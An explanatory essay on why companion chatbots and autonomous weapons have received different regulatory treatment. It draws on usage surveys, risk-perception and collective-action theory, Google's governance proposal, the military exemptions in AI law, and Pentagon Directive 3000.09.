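# Why consumer AI seems to escape regulation while military AI draws treaty talks

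## The products, the weapons and the kinds of law that apply to them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in both weapons and companionship products, and governments have treated the two very differently. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that 128 countries have ratified, met in Geneva for a week to discuss weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human. ABC News, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that they agreed to two more years of talks but to no binding rules. Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, was released without any regulator examining it first, and anyone with an iPhone can download it. AppGoblin's *Character AI*, a page of market estimates, lists it under Entertainment as a free app that earns money from advertising and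 in-app purchases.

Pairs like this one prompt the complaint that consumer AI escapes regulation while military AI draws treaty talks, but both halves need qualifying. Several jurisdictions have passed laws on companion apps since 2025, and the talks have produced no treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The products and the weapons

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system built or widely used for a lasting social or emotional relationship with its user. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), a study of the new chatbot rules, names Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI as specialised examples. The makers retrain or instruct a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to keep a consistent persona. The chatbots typically express affection and remember personal details, and some also send unprompted messages or offer romantic and sexual talk.

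The words "widely used for" matter in that definition because many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for the same thing. Legislators have sometimes used narrower definitions. *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review* (Ruckle, 2025) quotes AB 1064, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill covered only systems that retained information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue on matters personal to the user. It would not have covered a chatbot that never asked about feelings unprompted, however attached the user had become.

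Care AI is AI sold to support, monitor or provide company for people who need help, such as older people or people in distress, whether or not it counts as a medical product. One example is ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that Intuition Robotics designed for older people living alone. Therapy chatbots are also care AI. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, a survey of recent legal scholarship, describes them as tools that simulate an exchange of text messages and sometimes borrow techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Care AI overlaps heavily with companion chatbots. Whether a product is legally a medical device depends mostly on its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for.

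An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example, dating from the 1990s, is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto their source. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet in large numbers.

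AI decision support is military software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve. The best-known case is the US armed forces' Maven Smart System, which combines imagery and other sensor data and marks possible targets on a screen. Because a person approves the targets, such software falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

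### How many people use companion products

There is no single good figure for how many people use AI for companionship, because the answer depends heavily on what counts. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, puts the share at 27% of American adults who use the internet. It counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes. These include romantic chat and personal advice, but also amusement, so the figure includes people who wanted a joke from ChatGPT. Within this group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely (about 5% of adult internet users), 9% had used it for romantic chat (about 2%) and 31% considered their chatbot a friend (about 8%).

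Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, found that 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. This is hard to reconcile with the Elon survey, where only 8% of the companion users had opened Character.AI in the past six months and 83% had used ChatGPT. Many of Verasight's respondents probably counted ChatGPT or something like it as a companion app. The share of frequent users seems to be a better guide to serious use than the share who have ever tried one.

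Figures for young people are higher and vary even more. The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025) reported a survey in which nearly three in four American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half were regular users. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with one. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported a much lower figure from Gallup, which surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom said they had used AI as a companion. The wording of the questions seems a likelier cause of this gap than geography, since Gallup found the least interest in AI in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

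The analytics firm Appfigures counted 220 million downloads of companion apps worldwide by July 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*, though not everyone who downloads an app keeps using it. AppGoblin estimates that Character.AI's iPhone app had about 2.6 million monthly users in August 2026. General assistants have far more users. The ChatGPT app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). If one in twenty of them turned to it when lonely, that would be 50 million people. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would therefore miss much of the use of AI for companionship.

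The market also includes children too young for any of these surveys. Ruckle notes that BubblePal, a $149 device that clips onto a stuffed animal and makes it talk, had sold 200,000 units by October 2025.

### Four kinds of law

A treaty is an agreement that governments negotiate, and it binds only the states that ratify it. It applies to companies and soldiers through the national laws and orders that each government issues to carry it out. A weapons treaty can set rules before harm occurs, which is what campaigners want in this case. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) calls on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But the states with the most to give up can stay out of a treaty, or can block its text where talks require consensus, as they do under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The News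 International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules in Geneva, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

In premarket review, a regulator checks a product's safety before anyone may sell it. A legislature creates the requirement, an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it to each product, and the maker must comply. It is the most demanding treatment a consumer product can receive, and most never go through it. Carolyn Wheeler, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, wants the FDA to regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices, so that their makers would have to meet safety and effectiveness standards.

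Nearly all other consumer products face looser rules. Legislatures forbid deceptive or unfair conduct in general terms, companies sell without prior approval, and officials step in when something appears to have gone wrong. In the United States, those officials are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general. These laws bind any company that sells to the public, and the penalties can be large. Ruckle cites $275 million for the games company Epic under the federal law on children's online privacy. The chatbot statutes that California and New York passed in 2025 mostly fit this model. They set some duties in advance, such as a reminder to minors in California every three hours that the chatbot is not human, but they don't require official approval before a chatbot launches.

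A liability suit needs no new statute. An injured person, or the family, asks a court for compensation, and judges develop the law case by case. The judgment binds only the defendant, though other companies can read it and change their products. A suit's chances depend largely on whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Sellers of defective products are liable for the injuries those products cause, whereas online platforms in the United States have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields them from liability for what their users post. In 2025, a federal judge allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide, reasoning that an AI app can be a product. The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, also in The Regulatory Review, argues that courts should apply this framework to AI software generally,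 so that users could sue over harmful design or missing warnings. Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute instead of waiting for officials to act.

Treaties bind states, while premarket review, consumer protection and liability mostly bind companies. This makes weapons and chatbots harder to compare than they seem. Hardly any consumer product has its own treaty, so the lack of one for companion apps is not evidence of neglect.

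### Attention and binding rules

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing regulatory attention with binding rules. Regulatory attention is the time, text and debate that lawmakers and officials give to a subject, whether or not a rule follows. A binding rule is a legal duty that a court, regulator or treaty body can hold someone to.

Autonomous weapons have had plenty of attention. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, complained to ABC News that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference chair, Julien Thöni, said the participating states would start drafting an international instrument. In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

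Companion chatbots have a shorter regulatory history. Fraser and colleagues describe how, within six months, lawmakers went from treating them as a "low-risk" application, subject only to basic transparency duties under the European Union's AI Act, to regulating them directly. Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025. Which technology governments seem to have neglected therefore depends on whether one counts years of debate or enforceable rules.

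Some official acts are hard to classify as binding or nonbinding. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies had to answer, but the orders set no standard for the chatbots. Binding rules can also require very little, so the number of statutes may not show how strictly a product is regulated.

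### Why a companion app can seem low in stakes

The original "low-risk" label had some basis. A conversation with a companion chatbot consists of small exchanges, most of them harmless or pleasant. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, and 16% said they felt worse. Attachment also tends to grow slowly. Fraser and colleagues write that people often begin with a practical purpose and only later come to value the relationship. There may therefore be no clear point at which a regulator or the user could say the trouble began.

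Friends and doctors are badly placed to notice a problem with companion chatbot use, since 39% of companion users in the Elon survey had told AI things they would not tell other people. Fifteen per cent said that their chatbot at times made them feel less in touch with reality. Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they could not tell whether loneliness led to chatbot use or the other way round.

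Consumer AI users also have a choice. They downloaded the app, usually know that it is a machine, and can delete it. That is a serious reason for leaving adults alone, and nothing similar holds for a person whom a weapon targets. The reason is weaker for children. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that some companion platforms nominally for adults simply asked users their age, and that Character.AI was at that time openly marketing itself to children as young as 13. It is also weaker where the design discourages users from stopping. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users had the impression that their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking.

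Even when the stakes in each conversation are small, the number of conversations can make them large overall. The American public also does not seem to regard the products as harmless. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports for the Pew Research Center that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. But Pew published this finding in August 2026, after the first lawsuits and laws, so it is weak evidence of what people thought when the apps were new.

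### Three views of the contrast

One view is that political attention follows drama and organised campaigning more than harm, which would explain why weapons get a conference while everyday products are overlooked. A rival view is that regulation of consumer AI is further along, since companion chatbots are now subject to enforceable laws written specifically for them, while states are still only discussing such laws for autonomous weapons. A third view is that there is no anomaly, because different harms should be handled with different legal instruments, and a product people choose for themselves needs lighter regulation than a weapon.

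These views differ on what to count and on matters of fact. One factual dispute is whether attention to dramatic risks reduces attention to everyday ones, or whether the two draw on different officials and campaigners. Others are whether the Geneva talks have changed what any army may do, how much harm companion and care products cause, and whether existing medical device law covers the dangerous ones. The views also differ on whether everyday products have usually had to injure people before anyone regulated them, in which case the treatment of chatbots may not be unusual.

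## First view: attention follows drama and organisation more than harm

On this view, lawmakers spend most of their time on dangers that are easy to picture and that people have organised to fight, which are often not the dangers that hurt the most people. Psychologists, legal scholars and political scientists developed the research behind it long before companion chatbots existed, to explain, for example, why many Americans in the 1970s and 1980s feared nuclear power and buried chemicals more than they feared cars.

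### Why some dangers frighten people more than others

From the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on a series of scales, such as whether people chose to expose themselves, whether they could control the danger, and whether it killed one person at a time or many at once. Ratings on many of the scales rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, which reduces correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) maps 81 hazards on two such dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and if those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects.

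The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths more closely. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth and motor vehicles first.

Slovic's list included neither autonomous weapons nor chatbots, so their positions on his map are guesses, though fairly easy ones. The target of an autonomous weapon has not agreed to the risk, cannot control it and may well die, and an army could deploy such weapons in large numbers. People choose a companion app, can delete it and mostly enjoy it. The app would probably score higher on unknown risk, since it is new and any harm may take months to appear, but that dimension did less to make people want strict rules.

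None of this shows that dread is a mistake. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wanted expert cost-benefit analysis to correct public fears. They argued that disputes over risk also express people's cultural values, which such analysis leaves out. Someone can object to a machine choosing whom to kill, however few people it kills, without being wrong about the number of deaths. The claim that attention follows drama "more than harm" therefore depends on measuring harm by something like deaths and injuries, and some people who support a weapons treaty would reject that measure.

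### How alarm spreads

Slovic's scales describe what individuals feel. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, tried to explain how such feelings become law. Most people know little about most risks, so they judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a few people voice alarm, others who have no information of their own take the alarm as evidence and repeat it. Still others repeat it because doubting it would make them look callous. Each repetition brings the danger to mind more easily, which draws in more people. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and those who try to start one availability entrepreneurs. These may be activists, officials or companies. Business groups, for instance, publicise huge damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

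Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the school board for $1. More than 200 houses and a school followed. The canal overflowed in 1976, after several years of heavy rain, and the local newspaper began to report residents' fears. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who had read the stories, began taking a petition door to door. That August the state health commissioner and President Carter each declared an emergency, and the governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

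In 1980 someone leaked a study that found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed it, but the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody has ever shown that the site posed a significant risk. Scientists later discredited the chromosome study, and in 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported finding no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater.

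But the EPA had been drafting a law on hazardous waste before the publicity began. The alarm helped officials pass a law they already wanted, and it might have achieved much less if no draft had been ready.

Kuran and Sunstein think some cascades do good by drawing attention to real problems that people had been too timid or indifferent to raise. They also describe the reverse, where a lack of public concern keeps a serious danger out of discussion. If complaining about second-hand smoke makes a person seem petulant, they write, many people may suffer from it in silence, and none of them can change the custom alone. Something similar may happen with companion chatbots, since complaining about one usually means admitting to having become attached to it.

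A cascade usually needs an event to set it off. The political scientist Thomas Birkland called such events focusing events and defined them narrowly. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and industries have little chance to play it down beforehand. A large oil spill fits this definition well. COVID-19 fits poorly, even though it dominated the news and the work of the US Congress, because it built up over months and affected almost everyone.

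A user's gradual attachment to a chatbot is not a focusing event, but a suicide can become one if the family goes public. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) recounts the best-known case, that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 shortly after an exchange with a Character.AI companion.

Autonomous weapons are an odd case because diplomats began the Geneva talks over what such weapons might do, not in response to a disaster. If drama explains the attention, people must be reacting to an event they have only imagined.

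### Who organises and who does not

Alarm does not last long unless somebody keeps it going. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic account of who will do that work. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act together to further a shared interest unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward for taking part. This contradicted the common assumption that a shared interest is enough to make people act together.

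If a rule is worth *V* in total to the people it protects, one person receives a fraction *F* of that gain, and getting the rule adopted costs *C*, that person has reason to pay for the whole campaign only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. For example, a hypothetical chatbot rule might be worth $100 million in total to 10 million users. Each user would gain $10, so none would spend $1 million lobbying for it, but a company that expected to lose $20 million because of the rule would readily spend $1 million opposing it. The users could raise the same amount by contributing ten cents each, but each knows that ten cents makes no noticeable difference and that people who pay nothing would benefit from the rule too.

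Olson gave consumers as an example of a "forgotten group". He wrote that they are as numerous as any group in society but have no organisation to match that of the producers.

Later scholars disputed how much group size matters. Oliver and Marwell (1988) pointed out in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that women and African Americans have produced far larger movements in the United States than small groups such as Armenian Americans. A campaign needs enough committed people, and a large population is more likely to contain them. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) describes another challenge, a book by the Harvard professor Gunnar Trumbull on the political power of supposedly weak interests. Trumbull's book led Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution to consider seriously whether history had refuted Olson.

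Olson's theory is most useful for looking at who campaigns. The parents of children who died after using chatbots are few, and each has an enormous stake, so they are close to the kind of small group that Olson thought might act. Disarmament campaigners are harder to explain, because most of them work to protect other people. Olson admitted that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies of this kind. It can help explain why such campaigners face strong opponents, but not why they campaign.

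### Wilson's table

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, used the idea of concentrated and diffuse interests to classify policies. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on his 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*, he had sent students to study government agencies because he doubted the theory of "capture", which holds that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), sets out Wilson's four kinds of politics. The examples below come from Stanford GSB's lecture notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

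| Who bears the costs | Who gets the benefits | Kind of politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest group | Telecommunications rules |
| Many | A few | Client | Spending on rivers and harbours |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial | Closing loopholes |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | Increases in welfare |

Wilson's approach is based on how a proposal would change the present distribution of costs and benefits. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, calls it "marginalist" for this reason and contrasts it with that of Theodore Lowi, who classified policies by how likely the government was to use coercion and how it would do so.

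A law that requires companion chatbots to respond safely to talk of suicide and lets injured families sue is an example of entrepreneurial politics. The burden falls on the companies that run the chatbots, which have to build and test the safeguards, may lose some of their most devoted users' time, and face lawsuits. The benefits are spread over millions of users and their families, most of whom will never know that the law helped them.

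A treaty that bans weapons from selecting and attacking people without human control is also a case of entrepreneurial politics. The costs fall on the few armed forces furthest ahead with such weapons and on the companies that supply them, while the benefits go to anybody who might otherwise become a target in a future war, a very large group whose members cannot know they belong to it.

A different proposal could belong in a different part of the table. A law that shielded chatbot companies from lawsuits would be client politics, since a few companies would gain and the costs would be spread over the users. Proposals can also be hard to place. DeLong repeats an objection from another reviewer, the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that people often don't know how the costs and benefits will be distributed. A middle-sized country may not know whether autonomous weapons would help it more than they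 would help its enemies, in which case it can't tell what it would lose under a treaty.

In entrepreneurial politics, the opponents have a strong motive to organise and the beneficiaries have a weak one. Probably nothing happens unless somebody takes up the beneficiaries' cause. Since this is true of both the chatbot law and the treaty, Wilson's table cannot explain why governments have treated the two subjects so differently.

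### What has to be added to the table

Attention also depends on who takes up the cause. When autonomous weapons became an issue, organisations that dealt with arms and the laws of war, such as the Red Cross, already had lawyers, diplomatic contacts and experience of earlier treaties. Children's media groups such as Common Sense Media were also active before companion apps appeared, but they had many other products to follow, and hardly anyone spoke for adult users.

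Campaigners also need an image. The Brussels Times, The News International and ABC News all put "killer robots" in their headlines about the November 2026 talks, and readers can picture those from science fiction films. Unhealthy attachment to an app is harder to picture, because someone who has it looks like anyone else with a phone.

The choice of forum may matter as much as either of these. The parties to the CCW already met regularly in Geneva to discuss weapons, so they could take up autonomous weapons without creating a new institution. Chatbots had no such standing conference, so campaigners had to find a sponsor for a bill, usually in one legislature after another. But the CCW's members decide by consensus, which makes it very hard to agree on a rule there, even though it is fairly easy to get a subject discussed. In California it may be harder to win legislators' attention, and the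 governor can veto a bill. The Bennett School notes that he did so with AB 1064, which would have restricted minors' use of AI companions. Still, a campaigner there needs only a majority and the governor's agreement, not the consent of every member. This difference in decision rules could alone explain much of why weapons are ahead in years of debate and chatbots are ahead in enforceable rules.

Officials' own fears probably also affect what gets regulated. Wilson observed that federal officials often care most about avoiding catastrophe, and that their decisions depend on what they consider a catastrophe. In DeLong's example, an official at the Food and Drug Administration dreads approving another drug like thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, but worries less about patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval, because those deaths are hard to trace to anyone's decision.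 Similarly, it would be easy to blame an official who ignored autonomous weapons before a massacre, but much harder to know whom to blame for a gradual increase in loneliness.

Wilson would not have objected to these additions, because he put great weight on ideas as well as material interests and thought a single explanation of regulation was about as useful as a single explanation of disease. But the additions make the view harder to refute, since almost every successful cause has had a campaigner and an image.

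### How companies sort harms

Companies can also try to direct attention. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, argues that Google does this by classifying harms. In June 2026 the company published a plan for regulating AI in the United States. In Gondwe's reading, the plan divides the harms of AI into exceptional ones, which deserve a new regulator, and familiar ones, which existing law can mostly handle. Lawmakers who accept this division will focus on the harms Google classes as exceptional.

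Gondwe's deeper worry is that existing law is poorly suited to many of the harms of everyday AI. Most laws require a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution. Many effects of everyday AI build up through dependency and repeated small decisions, and several companies may have contributed to them. He gives the example of a local newsroom that loses readers and advertising as chatbots summarise its reporting, although no chatbot has clearly copied any one article. Cyberattacks and biological threats, by contrast, are dramatic and easy to imagine.

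Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) does make the main division, between the most advanced models and everyday applications. For the most advanced models, it proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The FARO would set safety standards, supervise yearly audits and verify that developers had taken precautions before they released a model. Google's concerns here are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For everyday applications such as chatbots, the paper argues that the federal government needs no new regulatory regimes that duplicate or conflict with existing law, which Congress could amend "in some cases". Google's announcement of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), presents the same two tracks.

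The section on children fits Gondwe's reading less well, because there Google asks for new federal requirements on how companion chatbots work. Chatbots would have to carry persistent disclaimers, filter out sexual and romantic content, avoid claiming to be a person and not promote emotional dependency. Companies could not use unpredictable rewards or game-like features that encourage unhealthy use by children. When a user raised suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause and show crisis resources. The rule on dependency addresses one of the gradual harms that Gondwe expects such a plan to overlook. He notes that Google wants to protect children from manipulative chatbots, but gives this little weight in his argument.

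He is still right about the institutions. Google would give frontier models a regulator with its own experts and audits, but it names no agency to enforce the rules for children and proposes no check on companion chatbots before release. Adults get less protection than children, although the suicide protocol seems to cover users of any age. An adult who slowly withdraws from friends in favour of a chatbot would have to rely mostly on general consumer law.

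Like Google's paper, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in the same month, puts dramatic threats first, opening with cyberattacks, biological misuse and other threats to national security. The papers show what companies want, but they don't show that lawmakers have listened. The first enforceable rules on companion chatbots came months before either paper, so the papers cannot explain the earlier neglect. We also learn little from them about weapons, since Google's headings cover children, jobs, energy, copyright and privacy, but not military AI. Gondwe has found a contrast between catastrophic and everyday harms from commercial AI, and extending it to the Geneva talks would take a further argument.

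Legislators can also overlook a harm without any influence from companies, because they wrote a law with other products in mind. The Bennett School points out in an article that the European Union's AI Act has rules on emotion recognition that cover only systems using biometric data, so they don't apply to a chatbot that infers a user's feelings from typed messages. The article's title says policy "hasn't noticed" AI companions, but the article appeared 18 days after California's governor signed the state's chatbot law, which it discusses as an early exception.

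### What the view predicts for weapons

Like chatbot companies, defence ministries and arms manufacturers are concentrated interests. They hold a stronger position in Geneva than any company holds in a state legislature, because a defence ministry belongs to one of the governments doing the negotiating, while a company has to persuade lawmakers. Olson wrote in 1965 that multitudes want peace but have no lobby to match the interests that may sometimes want war. If his theory is right, we should expect governments to talk about autonomous weapons but agree on very little.

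The view holds up reasonably well as an account of attention alone. Drama brought the subject to Geneva, and organised opposition has so far prevented a treaty. But the view cannot explain why governments control military AI more strictly than consumer AI, because they have not agreed to any such controls on autonomous weapons.

Chatbot regulation is harder for this view to explain. Three jurisdictions brought in rules within a few months, even though some of the world's richest companies stood to bear the costs and the beneficiaries were scattered. A defender of the view can reply, correctly, that the deaths of teenagers were dramatic and that their parents organised. But drama then explains both why weapons got talks without rules and why chatbots got rules with little prior discussion. Because the view fits both outcomes so easily, researchers who want to test it need to measure drama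 before they know the outcome, which they could do with Slovic's rating scales.

It may be fairer to compare dangers within each field, where the forum and the opponents stay roughly the same. If attention follows drama, autonomous weapons should attract more of it than military AI decision support, which looks like office work from the outside. This seems to be true, since the Geneva talks concern weapons that are still uncommon, while decision-support software such as Maven is already in service.

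On this view, one would also expect rules for consumer AI to address suicide and children before lonely adults, and this is roughly what has happened. California's law requires suicide prevention protocols as well as the reminders to minors. Proposals for toys show how strongly children attract lawmakers' interest. Axios reported in 2026 that no federal law regulated AI toys in the United States, but that a House bill would ban toys with chatbots altogether, a stricter measure than most lawmakers have proposed for any app adults use.

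Even in these comparisons, lawmakers might have set much the same priorities if they had cared about responsibility and consent rather than drama. A human who approves a target can be held responsible for that decision, and an adult can choose a companion app in a way that a small child cannot choose a toy.

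## Second view: military AI is the less regulated of the two

Supporters of the second view reject the assumption that governments control weapons more strictly than companion apps. They argue that armed forces have more legal freedom to use AI than companies have to sell chatbots. The new AI laws exempt military systems, and general consumer law applied to companion chatbots before any legislature wrote a statute for them.

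### The military exclusions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to how risky they are. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved. The exemption therefore covers a private contractor that builds targeting software for an army as well as the army itself. A program that a firm sells to both armies and hospitals still has to comply with the Act in its civilian use, because its purpose is not exclusively military.

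The Act covers companion chatbots, though it treats them lightly. Besides the transparency duties that Fraser and colleagues mention, the Act bans AI that is likely to cause significant harm by using manipulative techniques or exploiting a user's age or disability. Those bans apply to consumer products at every level of risk. The Act imposes no duties on purely military systems.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and that public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, excluded military systems, and the member governments then extended the exclusion to national security. The governments probably also had practical motives. Complying with the Act can mean showing outsiders how a system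 works, which few defence ministries would accept, and rivals outside the EU would not have to do the same.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". Governments had little need to press for this exclusion, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 already keeps defence out of its work. They also negotiated a clause that frees them from applying the convention to activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law.

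The United States has no general AI statute, but its executive branch makes a similar distinction. Civilian agencies follow AI rules from the president's budget office. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a separate policy for national security systems. That policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".

These clauses show only where the AI laws stop applying. Governments justified the European exclusion partly by pointing to other law, so the argument that military AI is less regulated depends on how much that other law requires.

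### What binds armed forces

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on the people who plan and order attacks, so a commander who launches an autonomous drone is still responsible for using it lawfully. Serious violations are war crimes, for which individuals can go to prison.

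Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most countries have joined, also requires states to review new weapons before anyone uses them. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For an autonomous weapon, reviewers might ask whether its sensors can tell a tank from a bus in the places where the army expects to fight. If the software changes after the review, they may have to ask again.

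This is the closest equivalent in warfare to premarket review, but each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. No international body checks the reviews. Only a minority of the treaty's members have publicly described a regular review procedure. The United States has never joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules.

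### Directive 3000.09

The main US rules specific to autonomous weapons are in an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test each system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or ask the operator for further input.

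Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. If a weapon's algorithms, targets or mission later change substantially, it needs both approvals again. On paper, this is far more than the maker of a companion chatbot has had to do before launch, which counts against the second view.

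However, people often think the directive is stricter than it is. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep citing a requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Human judgement can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each target. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need".

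The senior review isn't required for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, or for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems to leave out AI decision support such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

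The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but since the defence act for 2024, the secretary has had to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. As the Congressional Research Service notes, later acts added a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. He also called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) responded with a letter asking how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

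Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a new Pentagon command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation sought for the project, the secretary can delegate his existing authority.

Officials must follow the directive, but no court or outside regulator can enforce it against the Pentagon, so it is not a binding rule in the sense used so far. Some senators want to write its review process into statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would do this. The bill would also require a way to stop each weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. Liang thought its passage uncertain, and the House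 committee's version left more to the Pentagon. If the Senate text became law, the case for the second view would be much weaker in the United States.

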